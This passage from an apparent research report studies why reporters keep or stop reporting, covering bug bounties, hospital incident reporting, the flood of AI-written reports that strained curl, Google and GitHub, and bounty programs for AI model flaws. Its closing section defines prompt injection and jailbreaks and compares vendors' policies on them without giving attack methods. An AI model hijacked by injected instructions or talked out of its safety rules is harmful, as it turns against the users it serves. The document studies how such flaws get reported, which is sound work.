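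Hata and colleagues recommend that managers find out whether they have specialists, show them appreciation and give them a way to talk to the company. They suggest attracting other contributors with reasonable bounties. For AI, the specialists might be people who study one kind of failure in depth, and they may well follow it across several companies' models. If so, a single developer's records would make them look less persistent than they are.

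### How long bounty hunters keep reporting

The most detailed figures on repeat participation come from Walshe's doctoral thesis, *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes*. Bugcrowd, another large platform, shows each user's reports over time. From its early 2021 data, Walshe collected the histories of 6,813 people who had made at least one valid report to a public program.

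Among people who had reported on at least two occasions, 95% of repeat reports came within 289 days of the previous one, so he counted anyone silent for longer than that as inactive. By this measure, 2,610 people, or about 38%, had left. The true share is probably higher, because nobody whose account was less than 289 days old could count as inactive. Among accounts older than nine months, 44% were inactive.

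| Age of account | People | Inactive | Inactive among the top 100 | Average chance of reporting again in the next period (all; top 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–22 months | 2,220 | 29% | 0 of 3 | 0.39; 0.98 (next month) |
| About 2–4 years | 2,135 | 50% | 1 of 28 | 0.39; 0.94 (next quarter) |
| 5–9 years | 1,426 | 64% | 18 of 69 | 0.39; 0.87 (next year) |

The last column measures nearly the same thing as the return probability r in the model at the start, except that Walshe's hunters can skip a period and come back later. The gap between 0.39 and 0.98 is about as large as the gap between the model's two invented groups. But Walshe picked the top 100 by the number of bugs they had found, more than 193 each. Almost nobody finds that many without reporting regularly, so the group's high return rates don't show what made its members persist.

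Each row also covers a different group of people, and those who joined in 2012 may have differed from those who joined in 2019. The table therefore does not show that a group of newcomers will go from 29% inactive to 64% as it ages. Walshe's inactive group also probably includes many people who no longer report to Bugcrowd's public programs but still report bugs elsewhere, perhaps on HackerOne or in private programs.

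Bugcrowd had more than 200,000 accounts, but Walshe estimated that only about 10,530 of their owners, or 5%, had ever made a valid report to a public program. That total includes an estimate for people who hid their names. Some of the other 95% may have searched and found nothing, or reported something that the company rejected, but many may never have tried.

Walshe concludes that long-term bounty hunting is not viable for most people. The figures are consistent with this, but they do not include earnings, hours or reasons for leaving. A student who stops after reporting two bugs, for example, may have left for a security job rather than because bounty hunting was unprofitable. To test viability, a platform would have to compare people's hourly earnings, counting the hours in which they found nothing, with whether they came back. None of these studies links a person's payment to that person's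 next report. A bounty program could do so with its own records, for example by comparing people paid just before an increase in rewards with people paid just after it.

Losing most reporters does not necessarily reduce the number of reports. Walshe also found that HackerOne programs received reports at about 12.5 times their long-term average rate in the first five days after launch. The rate fell below that average after about 120 days, but among 93 programs more than three years old, it then stayed almost level until the end of the third year.

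This seems to contradict the curve from Maillart and colleagues, in which reports fall by about 60% between day 100 and the end of year three. It also differs from Sridhar and Ng, who found that older programs received fewer reports, other things being equal. The programs Walshe studied had all survived for three years, and many had probably added software or raised bounties along the way. HackerOne was also growing quickly, so new hunters could replace those who left. A new AI bounty may not be on a growing platform, in which case losing its first reporters would reduce reports much sooner.

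## What reporters say in surveys and interviews

Bounty records show when people stop reporting but rarely why. Researchers have asked reporters why, mostly in hospitals. Reviews of these studies cover anything that keeps staff from reporting, so they mix people who stopped reporting with people who never started.

### Why hospital staff don't report

The largest count of barriers to reporting comes from *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (2017). Archer, Hull and colleagues read 110 articles covering more than 29,000 staff and found barriers mentioned 748 times.

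| Reason for not reporting | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Fear of consequences | 161 |
| Low value placed on reporting | 53 |
| Workload and other priorities | 50 |
| Unclear how reporting works | 36 |
| Unclear what counts as an incident | 31 |
| Time needed to fill in the form | 29 |
| Complicated process | 28 |
| No feedback | 26 |

Fear ranks first partly because the researchers grouped nine kinds of it, including fear of lawsuits (30 mentions), blame (24) and being judged (22). But it still ranks first if we also group workload, slow forms, complicated procedures and poor access to forms, which total 134 mentions.

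Lack of feedback probably also explains some of the 53 mentions of low value, so it may matter more than it appears to. Staff who saw little value in reporting typically thought it led to no improvement, and *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a 2018 commentary, attributes some reporters' disillusionment to missing feedback. Feedback was also the most common single factor among the 372 mentions of things that encourage reporting, with 29 mentions.

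Archer and colleagues also counted how often studies found no effect. This happened 12 times each for fear and for staff's attitudes to reporting. Since studies identified fear as a barrier much more often than attitudes, the evidence for fear is more consistent. In 13 mentions, fear made people report more, perhaps because a report on file can protect them later, as it does for US pilots.

Feedback comes up somewhat more often in interviews. Mahmoud, Thavorn and colleagues (2023), in *Barriers and facilitators to improving patient safety learning systems*, reviewed 22 qualitative studies with 781 hospital staff and extracted 375 factors that help or hinder reporting systems. Feedback and shared lessons made up 31 of these, or 8%, while in the larger review feedback made up about 5% of barriers and encouragements combined. This may be because people in interviews can raise whatever bothers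 them, or because the 2023 review deliberately looked at what happens after a report is filed. Confidentiality accounted for 41 factors, support for the reporter for 31, a blame-free culture for 28, and time and equipment for 21. The first three, which all involve fear to some extent, make up 27% of the total.

The two reviews may overlap, since ten of the 22 qualitative studies date from 2013 or earlier and could also be in the larger review. *Factors influencing patient safety incident reporting in African healthcare organisations* (2025) adds different evidence, from 51 studies with 15,089 staff in 11 countries. It gives no counts for each barrier but describes fear of reprisal as the most common. Possible reprisals included pay cuts, dismissal and violence from patients' families. One participant expected that "someone is going to hit me hard with the report". Some hospitals had no reporting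 system.

### Whether staff are right to doubt that reporting helps

Staff who think that reporting changes little may be partly right. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies. Eight compared incident reports with other ways of finding problems, such as reading patients' records, and gave no firm evidence that reports work better. At one English hospital, the records showed unplanned transfers to intensive care and unplanned returns to the operating theatre, none of which anyone had reported. At an Australian intensive care unit, by contrast, reports revealed more preventable incidents than the records did and took fewer resources, but senior doctors there had been encouraging staff to report during ward rounds.

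The other 35 studies looked at what hospitals did with the reports. In 33 of them, hospitals corrected a procedure, for example by adding bar codes to blood samples or having two people check a drug. Few studies measured whether patients then suffered less harm. Hospitals in 12 studies responded with staff training, but only one of those studies showed that the training reduced errors. Death rates, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell by 26% in a group of US hospitals, but those hospitals were running several other safety programs at the time.

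The evidence for some apparent successes is also a fall in reports, which may only mean that staff reported less. For example, a secure hospital in Wales changed its staffing after reports showed when violence and self-harm peaked, and reported incidents then fell over two years.

Reports seem to do the most good at the largest and smallest scales. Reports of suspected side effects sent to the US drug regulator from 1969 to 2002 led to many new label warnings, and 75 products left the market over safety concerns. Clinical teams that ran their own reporting could make lasting changes. Stavropoulou and colleagues saw less benefit in central hospital offices, which operate at a scale between the two. For an AI developer, this suggests sending reports straight to the engineers who can fix the failure, and pooling reports of rare failures across companies.

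The review cites an estimate that reporting in the English system takes as much staff time as 1,184 health service employees filling in forms full-time. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a study in which only 3% of reports, after processing, contained a written recommendation on how to stop the incident happening again. If most reports lead to nothing, honest feedback will confirm reporters' doubts that reporting makes a difference.

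### What Finnish drug-reaction reporters want

Health workers in Finland have no duty to report side effects of medicines. Sandberg, Salminen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 132 of them through trade unions and a medical website for *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*. Only 23 knew that reporting was voluntary, and 53 thought it was compulsory. Three quarters of the respondents were pharmacists, so the results are weak evidence about doctors and nurses.

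When the researchers asked what would most increase reporting, 42% of respondents (56 people) chose feedback and 78% chose training. Fifteen of the 20 physicians wanted software that would create the report from the patient's record. People who had reported before and people who had not gave similar answers.

The survey also asked whether follow-up questions from the receiver put reporters off. Of the 19 people who had received such questions, 16 (84%) said the prospect of them made no difference to their willingness to report, but with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 97%. Ten of the 19 felt positive about the questions, in some cases because they showed that somebody had noticed the report. Reporters wanted to be asked soon, before they forgot the details. An AI developer that needs to know a user's settings or earlier prompts can probably ask without losing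 the reporter, and the question may also be the first sign that someone is reading.

Fifty respondents admitted that they had not always reported a suspected reaction. The most common reason, given by 33 of them, was that the reaction was already known. AI users may reason the same way about a chatbot that invents facts. A developer that wants to know how often a familiar failure occurs would have to tell people that repeat reports are useful.

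Ten of the 12 people in this group who had never reported anything said they hadn't because it was unclear how to. Only two of the 38 who had reported before gave that reason for skipping a later report. Clearer instructions may therefore recruit new reporters without doing much to keep existing ones.

### What bounty hunters value and what annoys them

The fullest evidence on paid reporters comes from *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, by Akgul and colleagues, which combines three studies. In the first, 56 hunters listed in their own words what mattered to them. The researchers condensed the answers into 54 factors, which 159 hunters rated on a seven-point scale in the second study. In the third, the researchers interviewed 24 hunters about the reasons behind their answers.

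From the ratings, Akgul and colleagues estimated a score π for each factor. The chance that a hunter prefers factor j to factor k is

π_j / (π_j + π_k).

For example, scope (the range of products and bugs a program accepts) scored 0.156 as a reason for choosing a program, and the program's age scored 0.023. Under the model, scope therefore matters more than age in 87% of comparisons. The researchers scored each column of the table below separately, so scores can be compared only within a column.

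| Rank | Choosing a program | Complaints | Benefits of bug hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scope (0.156) | Slow or missing replies (0.130) | Money (0.191) |
| 2 | Expected reward (0.120) | Disappointing decisions (0.120) | Learning (0.170) |
| 3 | Table of payments (0.117) | Unclear scope (0.082) | Enjoyment (0.140) |
| 4 | Familiar technology (0.113) | Poor support from the platform (0.079) | Legal safe harbor (0.118) |
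| 5 | Legal safe harbor (0.098) | Duplicates (0.078) | Flexible work (0.095) |
| Last | Company's country (0.006) | Language difficulties (0.014) | Merchandise and similar rewards (0.013) |

Hunters choose programs mainly by their chances of finding a bug and being paid for it, but their two strongest complaints are about what happens after they report. A company could therefore attract many hunters with a broad scope and high rewards, then lose them by not answering. How a company treats hunters also affects their choice somewhat, since a reputation for being pleasant to work with ranked sixth among their reasons for choosing a program.

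Seventeen interviewees described what they meant by a slow response. Some meant the wait for a first reply, others the wait for a severity rating, payment or a fix. Five described programs that never answered. Four said they would accept late payment if the company kept them informed, which costs much less than paying faster.

Sixteen reporters had disagreed with a program about a decision, usually over whether a bug counted, how severe it was or whether it was a duplicate. Two said they sometimes keep a possible bug to themselves to avoid an argument about scope. Four said being added to the original report helped when theirs was a duplicate, even without payment, because it showed that the company was not lying. AI developers could easily add people to original reports too, at least when those reports contain nothing too sensitive to share.

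Smaller obstacles can also make someone quit a program. In the longer version of *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, a hunter describes giving up on a social media site because its automated firewall kept blocking the tests. An AI company whose filters suspend accounts for sending attack prompts could lose testers this way without noticing.

Reputation came second to last among the benefits, which weakens the case for models in which public recognition partly replaces cash. Hunters may still want reputation for its practical benefits. Nine interviewees said that programs don't take people with little reputation seriously, and five said that a good reputation leads to invitations to private programs, where there may be less competition.

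Learning ranked almost as high as money. Eighteen interviewees learned by reading bug reports that companies had made public, and ten also used these to judge how a program treats people. Publishing resolved reports, with the company's replies, could therefore train new reporters and reassure existing ones.

Sixteen interviewees thought programs without a legal safe harbor were risky, and six would not consider joining one. Yet legal threats ranked second to last among the complaints, probably because hunters avoid the programs that might sue them.

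### Why stated reasons can mislead

In the two bounty surveys, how often people mentioned something was a poor guide to how much it mattered to them. Only four of the 56 hunters in the first survey listed safe harbor as a reason for choosing a program, but it ranked fifth of 15 reasons when the second group rated them. Twenty-three hunters listed difficult managers as a problem, but that complaint ranked 12th of 16 in the second survey. Across all 16 complaints, the rank correlation between the number of people who listed a complaint and its later score is about 0.46. Part of the mismatch may come from rewording, because the second survey covered difficult managers and disappointing decisions separately.

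The hospital reviews only count mentions of each factor. Fear has six times as many mentions as feedback, but that doesn't show it matters six times as much. The reviewers acknowledge that some factors may come up often because researchers studied them more, and 72 of the 110 articles in the larger review used questionnaires, whose designers choose most of the topics.

These studies also miss most of the people who quit. Akgul and colleagues recruited most of the 159 hunters by contacting people who had a public bug report from the first half of 2020. Suppose that 400 of a program's 1,000 reporters care a great deal about replies and the program rarely sends any. If 300 of those 400 leave, along with 150 of the other 600, a survey of the remaining 550 will find that only 18% care a great deal about replies, although 67% of those who left did. Surveys can also overstate how much reporters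 care about replies, because people with a grievance may be more willing to answer.

The first bounty survey asked why hunters leave programs, but the answers overlapped with general complaints, so the researchers merged the two lists before the second survey. The scores therefore show what hunters find most troublesome, which may differ from what makes them leave.

People's accounts of their own behaviour can be unreliable too. In the Finnish survey, 78% of those who had never reported a side effect said they had always reported the ones they noticed, compared with 51% of those who had reported at least once. Sandberg and colleagues find it hard to believe that experienced professionals had never come across a side effect, and suspect that many fail to recognise them. Most Swedish doctors in the lottery-ticket study doubted that a small bonus would help, but reports in their county rose.

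Bug hunters rate money as the greatest benefit, yet Google's higher rewards brought in few extra bugs overall. Both findings can be true, because people may refuse to work without pay but have little time to do more when pay rises. Surveys would be more useful if developers asked reporters why they report, then checked who reported again, and also contacted people who hadn't reported anything for six months.

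### Where nurses, pharmacists and bounty hunters differ

All these groups want to know what to report and what happened to their reports. Unclear scope is the hunters' third-largest complaint, and unclear rules about how or what to report are mentioned 67 times in the largest hospital review. Because the groups differ so much in pay, training and risk, their agreement is fairly good evidence that unclear rules and a lack of feedback are both real problems.

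Reporters in different fields differ most on fear. A nurse who reports a colleague's mistake has to work the next day with that colleague, who may be senior to her. Mahmoud and colleagues describe junior staff who were afraid to report their seniors, and seniors who stopped them from reporting. A bug bounty hunter reports a fault in software that strangers wrote, usually to a company that has invited such reports. The Finnish pharmacists were reporting a drug's effects, which seldom meant accusing anybody, and none of their main reasons for not reporting involved fear.

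Nurses who dislike a reporting system are more likely than bug bounty hunters to stop reporting altogether, because they usually have only their own hospital's system, while hunters can switch to another program.

Most people who notice a bad answer from a chatbot are probably most like the pharmacists. They accuse no colleague, expect no payment, and may assume that the company already knows. Independent researchers who test a model's safety rules are more like the bounty hunters, and they too need legal protection. An AI company's employee who reports a colleague's mistake is in a similar position to the nurse. These comparisons are guesses based on each group's circumstances. Longpre and colleagues consulted experts about AI flaw reporting, so their consultations cannot show what ordinary users want.

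## When reports outrun the people who read them

The bounty hunters complained most strongly about slow or missing replies. A company can end up ignoring reporters unintentionally if it receives more reports than its staff can read. This may happen when a program becomes popular or when reports become easier to write. In 2025 and 2026, language models made reports much easier to write, and several software bug-reporting programs closed or narrowed their channels.

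### How a backlog delays every reply

A team that can clear 12 reports a day keeps up if 10 arrive each day, but if 20 arrive, the backlog grows by 8 a day. After 30 days it reaches 240, and a valid report filed then waits 20 days for an answer. The reporter in the earlier model stopped after two unanswered reports. If she files one a week and takes a week's silence as a refusal, she quits after two weeks, before the first answer arrives.

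The backlog also remains after the surge in reports ends. If arrivals fall back to 10 a day, the team shrinks the queue by only 2 reports a day and needs another 120 days to clear it.

The effect on the product depends on whether the extra reports are valid. Suppose 2 of the original 10 daily reports were valid. If the 10 extra reports are all invalid, only a tenth of the queue is valid, and the team handles 1.2 valid reports a day instead of 2, even though it is working harder. If the extra reports are all valid, the team handles 7.2 valid reports a day, but reporters still wait 20 days. They would probably wait longer, because valid reports take more work. If that work slowed the team to 8 reports a day, a reporter who filed on day 30 would wait 45 days.

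One way to handle too many reports is to review all of them briefly and study only some in depth. In an undated article by InvestigateWest, the director of NASA's aviation reporting system said that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only 20%. This is less of a problem for pilots, who get proof of filing either way, than for bounty hunters, who get nothing from a brief review.

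### How curl's bounty ended

Curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and servers. In April 2019 its developers began paying people who reported security flaws, later with money from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that HackerOne manages. By late 2024 they had received 477 reports and confirmed 15% as vulnerabilities. The seven-person security team usually replied within an hour. About 65% of the reports described no bug, but the team needed only minutes to dismiss most of these.

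Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's reports were "AI slop". These were machine-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and some included invented functions and crash logs. About 5% of all reports were genuine. Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, so the eight that arrived in one week amounted to 12 to 96 hours of work. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

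Curl stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026, after confirming 87 vulnerabilities and paying more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) lists reasons that include the toll on the team and reporters who argued that their findings were severe but seldom helped to fix them.

Up to that point, reporters had not waited long for a first reply. In September 2025 the team still answered within an hour on average, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. The overload wore out the maintainers before it affected reporters, so a program may still reply quickly until shortly before it closes.

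### When the reports became true

Reports dropped after the payments stopped, but by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed, about the same share as before language models. The last two columns of this table are the published rates multiplied by the published shares.

| Period | Reports a week | Confirmed share | Confirmed a week | Other reports a week |
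|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 1.7 | 15% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| First half of 2025 | 2 | 5% | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| September 2025 | 3–4 | under 5% | under 0.2 | over 3 |
| April 2026 | 8.4 | 15–16% | 1.3 | 7.1 |

The share of reports that were valid recovered completely, but the number that were not vulnerabilities more than tripled from early 2025. Many of these described real bugs that had no effect on security. A program that tracked only the valid share would have missed the increase in work.

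Good reports also take longer to handle. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that each issue takes hours to days of work. Someone has to test the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, find when the bug first appeared and draft a public warning. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg describes spending almost every working day on them and asks reporters to forgive slow replies.

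About ten reports a day came in over one weekend in October and the days after it. By then, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop*, false reports were practically gone, and all of the hundreds received in recent months had involved AI. A filter that rejected machine-written text would therefore have rejected every true report as well.

On November 5, Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, from a free scanning service that curl had joined. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the number confirmed. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still waiting for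 a fix.

### Google and GitHub restrict their programs

Google runs a bounty for the open-source software it publishes, separate from the program that raised its rewards in 2024. In March 2026 it said it had seen a "massive surge in AI-generated reports" to this bounty program. Some described impossible ways to trigger a bug, and others pointed to real coding errors in places where they could do little harm. Google stopped paying for some minor flaws and began requiring stronger proof for certain reports, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service. The headline of CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) goes further than the article's quotes from Google, in which the company asks for better evidence.

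The new rules were not enough, and on October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in this program (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). It still accepts reports of supply-chain compromises and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions and said the "vast majority" of them were invalid. The Hacker News noted that Google gave no figures and did not say whether AI tools had produced the submissions.

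Google and curl may be describing similar reports, even though their accounts seem to conflict. About 85% of curl's reports in April were also invalid by the standard of a bounty, though many identified real bugs. Google was also still offering money, which may have attracted more people willing to submit a weak report in the hope of being paid.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, faced a growing queue as well. In May 2026 it began to require working proof and replaced cash with merchandise for low-risk findings, according to a summary by daily.dev. Two months later, GitHub (2026) split the program into a public part and a better-paid one for invited researchers, with these rates from July 27:

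| Severity | Public program | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public bounty rates were at most half the earlier ones at every level (The Hacker News, *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier*, 2026). GitHub's announcement doesn't give the number of reports or the share that were valid, so outsiders cannot tell how bad the problem was or whether the split between public and VIP tiers has helped.

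### Reputation thresholds and invitations

A reputation threshold deters people who have a reputation to lose. HackerOne lowers a user's score when a company rejects a report as not applicable, but Stenberg complained in 2025 that newcomers could open another account the next week. Curl's maintainers considered setting a minimum score, but according to a 2025 discussion on curl's mailing list, HackerOne had no such setting for them. Stenberg also thought it disrespectful to let people write a report and then close it because of their score.

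GitHub's version gives people below the threshold up to four initial submissions. Suppose one valid report among the four is enough to stay. A careful person whose reports are valid half the time has a 94% chance of getting through, while an honest beginner of average skill, at curl's long-run rate of 15%, has a 48% chance. A determined nuisance whose reports are valid 5% of the time has a 19% chance, but can raise it to 64% by opening five accounts.

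Invitation-only tiers let a company keep replying promptly to the people it already knows. In the backlog example, suppose 2 of the 20 daily reports come from invited researchers and the team answers those at once. It can then answer only 10 of the other 18 each day, so the backlog still reaches 240 after a month, and everyone else waits 24 days instead of 20. The slightly longer wait is acceptable if the invited group finds most of the serious flaws, as a small group did at Google.

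Newcomers also earn less. At GitHub, a researcher can qualify for an invitation with four medium findings, which earn $8,000 in the public program but would earn an invited researcher $30,000. Some people who would have become persistent reporters may never qualify, and the company will not know who they were.

### Proof, limits and deposits

Requiring proof stops people from forwarding untested output from a scanner or chatbot. It used to stop unskilled people too, but Stenberg writes that building a working demonstration was once a complicated part of a reporter's job, and "now it's just a prompt or two". Google's halt seven months after it asked for stronger proof in March is consistent with his account, though the new rule covered only some reports.

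Proof still helps once a report arrives, because the receiver can run it. In May, Google's Chrome bug bounty program asked for concise reports with only a reproducer and the files needed to check it, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. The same rule would suit some AI flaws well, because a developer can automatically run a submitted prompt 50 times and see how often the model fails. But a user who saw one dangerous answer may be unable to reproduce it, and strict proof rules would turn that user away along with careless reporters.

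Limits on submissions deter people who send a lot at once. In October 2026 curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed code changes), whether or not they use AI. Stenberg explained in his October 24 newsletter that the project would rather have each one done properly before the next. A similar cap on flaw reports would limit the backlog, since 100 reporters could have at most 200 reports open. It would hardly affect a newcomer with one finding, but a productive researcher would have to wait for the company to catch up and might take the next flaw elsewhere. People can get around this rule too by opening extra accounts.

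A refundable deposit would make weak reports expensive. Suppose the bounty is $500, roughly what curl used to pay for a minor flaw, and reporters lose a $30 deposit if their report is invalid. Someone who is right 5% of the time would lose an average of $3.50 per report. Someone who is right 15% of the time would gain an average of $49.50, and someone who is right half the time would gain $235.

In theory, a deposit separates the groups better than any other remedy. But beginners don't know how often they will be right, and $30 is a lot of money in some countries. Curl decided against a fee because international payments and refunds would create work, and because a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. Curl also no longer pays for reports, so with a deposit even the best reporters could lose money but not earn any.

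### Automated triage

Automated triage does not deter anyone from filing, so its value depends on how well it sorts reports. Curl runs about 200 automated jobs on each proposed code change, and no one needs to review the change until it passes them. Curl has no equivalent for written security reports.

The Anthropic scan suggests why that would be hard to build. The system was good at finding bugs, but it labeled 45 of them vulnerabilities and the maintainers accepted only five. A similar model sorting incoming reports would probably make the same mistake and pass most of them on. If its operators made it stricter, it might reject an honest newcomer's report of an unusual flaw without any person having considered it.

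Machines seem better suited to reproducing failures and grouping duplicate reports. Duplicates have become common because many people run the same tools on the same code. Once the duplicates are grouped, one person could decide on the whole group and send an explanation to everyone who reported the failure.

### Stopping payment or closing the door

Ending rewards deters people who report for income, including skilled professionals and people who submit careless reports in the hope of being paid. Its effect on curl is hard to isolate because the project moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. Reports fell, and Stenberg acknowledged in his February 12 newsletter that the move might be the reason. Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. Reports then came back in greater numbers than before.

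The false reports did not come back, but better AI tools are a likelier explanation for much of the change than the removal of payment. When Stenberg asked around, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same surge of better reports. Money cannot fully explain the original flood either. Ruby, Node.js and Rails also paid for reports, yet HackerOne's figures showed that the number they received was flat or slightly falling over the previous year.

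The Internet Bug Bounty paused submissions in spring 2026. HackerOne said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted, in a statement quoted by Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*. After the pause, Node.js still accepted reports but no longer paid for them, according to InfoWorld. Chrome kept paying but cut some rewards to about a tenth of their previous amount, researchers told SecurityWeek. Google still expected to pay more across its programs in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

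Curl also stopped accepting vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with support contracts, and announced when it would reopen. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes great relief among the maintainers and no known harm, though it was written on the day the break ended. The maintainers had feared a flood of reports in August, but seven arrived in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's newsletter of August 8.

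That was good news for the team, but it's unclear what happened to the missing reports. At May's rate, July would have brought more than 30. Some people may have filed later, and others may have found that curl had already fixed the bug. Others probably never came back to report theirs, though nobody has counted how many did.

Since October 26, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where volunteers can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of reports in recent years fell below high severity. Public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws. An AI developer would find this policy harder to copy, because anyone who reads a working prompt can use it.

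When curl ended its bounty, it also promised to keep banning and publicly ridiculing anyone who sent AI slop. This could easily drive away honest people, much as blame keeps nurses from reporting. Stenberg had written half a year earlier that many of these reporters believed they were helping, so a beginner misled by a chatbot faces public embarrassment for a mistake.

### Whether skilled reporters left

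The closures and new rules are well documented, but there is little evidence about which reporters left because of them. When curl stopped paying, Stenberg expected its most valued reporters to keep sending what they found. The number of confirmed flaws later rose, but that doesn't show whether the earlier reporters stayed, because new people with AI tools could have found those flaws.

Losing one prolific reporter would matter a great deal to a program like curl's. By late 2024 it had paid 27 people for finding 69 vulnerabilities. One of them, Harry Sintonen, had found 25, as many as the 22 people who had earned one or two rewards each had found between them.

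The security firm Cobalt surveyed professional testers and reported that many prefer contracts to open bounties. Help Net Security's *Bug bounties are broken, and the best security pros are moving on* lists their complaints, including late payment, disputes over severity and a race to submit simple findings. These complaints are believable because Akgul and colleagues heard much the same from bounty hunters. The survey is weaker evidence for the headline's claim that testers are leaving. Cobalt sells contract testing, and the article gives no sample size. Most respondents also already worked mainly as contract testers, so their preference for contracts does not show that they used to report to bounties and stopped.

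A researcher could get a better answer from curl's records. The project publishes reports after closing them, so the researcher could count how many of the 27 paid reporters sent anything in the year before the payments ended and in the year after. Comparing these reporters with paid reporters at a similar project that kept its bounty would help separate the effect of losing the payments from the effect of better tools.

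## Bug bounties and flaw disclosure programs for AI models

AI developers adopted bug bounties from software security. Bounties still suit ordinary security holes, such as one that lets a customer read another customer's chats. They are much less suited to flaws in what the model itself writes or does, and many programs refuse reports of these flaws or send them to an inbox that offers no payment.

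### Why model flaws fit software bounties badly

A software bug usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps, but a model's output varies between runs. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 1,000 attempts. An engineer who tries the question 50 times has a 95% chance of not seeing the failure. If a million people ask the question, about 1,000 of them will see the failure.

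OpenAI's safety bounty covers cases where an attacker's text takes over a user's AI agent, but only if the behaviour occurs at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). A flaw that meets this threshold can still fail the check by chance. If it works 60% of the time and an engineer tries it ten times, it has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. With 50 tries, the chance of succeeding less than half the time drops to about 6%.

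In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend that reports state how often the bad output appears. An engineer who sees a count such as "4 of 100 attempts" would know that a few normal answers are little evidence that the flaw is absent. At that rate, ten attempts would produce no bad output about two thirds of the time.

People also disagree about how severe a model's flaws are. The severity of a software vulnerability depends mostly on what an attacker could reach through it. The severity of a harmful answer also depends on what the reader could have learned elsewhere, and OpenAI's safety bounty excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine. Anthropic pays for certain failures according to how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are, but its scoring guide is internal, so a tester who gets a low payment can't check it against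 the guide. Disappointing decisions were the bounty hunters' second-strongest complaint, and unpublished criteria seem likely to cause more of them.

Many model flaws have no complete fix. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A developer may block one wording of a harmful request while similar wordings still work. It must then decide whether the next variation reported is a new flaw or a duplicate. Anthropic's security bounty pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. That rule can work for code, where engineers can find the faulty lines, but often nobody knows whether two model failures have the same cause.

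One flaw may also affect many developers, because similar models tend to share weaknesses. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected organisation. Each developer sets its own scope and pays only the first person to report a flaw to it, so one company could pay a researcher for a discovery that another refuses to reward.

### Which flaws companies accept

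*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors, ranging from model developers to makers of apps and data tools. It found no public reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). About 40% ran bounties, including ten private ones for invited researchers.

Only 48 of the vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table counts how often those policies declared each type of flaw in or out of scope. Prompt injection means inserting an attacker's instructions into a model's input so that the model follows them, and a jailbreak gets a model to break its safety rules.

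| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept flaws that resemble traditional security failures, whatever role the model plays in them. A leak of customer data, for example, qualifies whether the attacker exploited a database or a chatbot. The counts are small, and they exclude companies that may accept AI reports even though their policies do not mention AI. One such company is Cursor, which makes a coding tool and has fixed a serious prompt injection flaw.

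Programs are least likely to accept reports of the failures that the public hears about most. Piao and colleagues looked at about 320 incidents involving vendors in their sample, drawn from a public database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably exaggerates how common these failures are compared with less publicized security breaches. Still, a user who sees a chatbot give racist answers will usually find that the bounty does not cover them.

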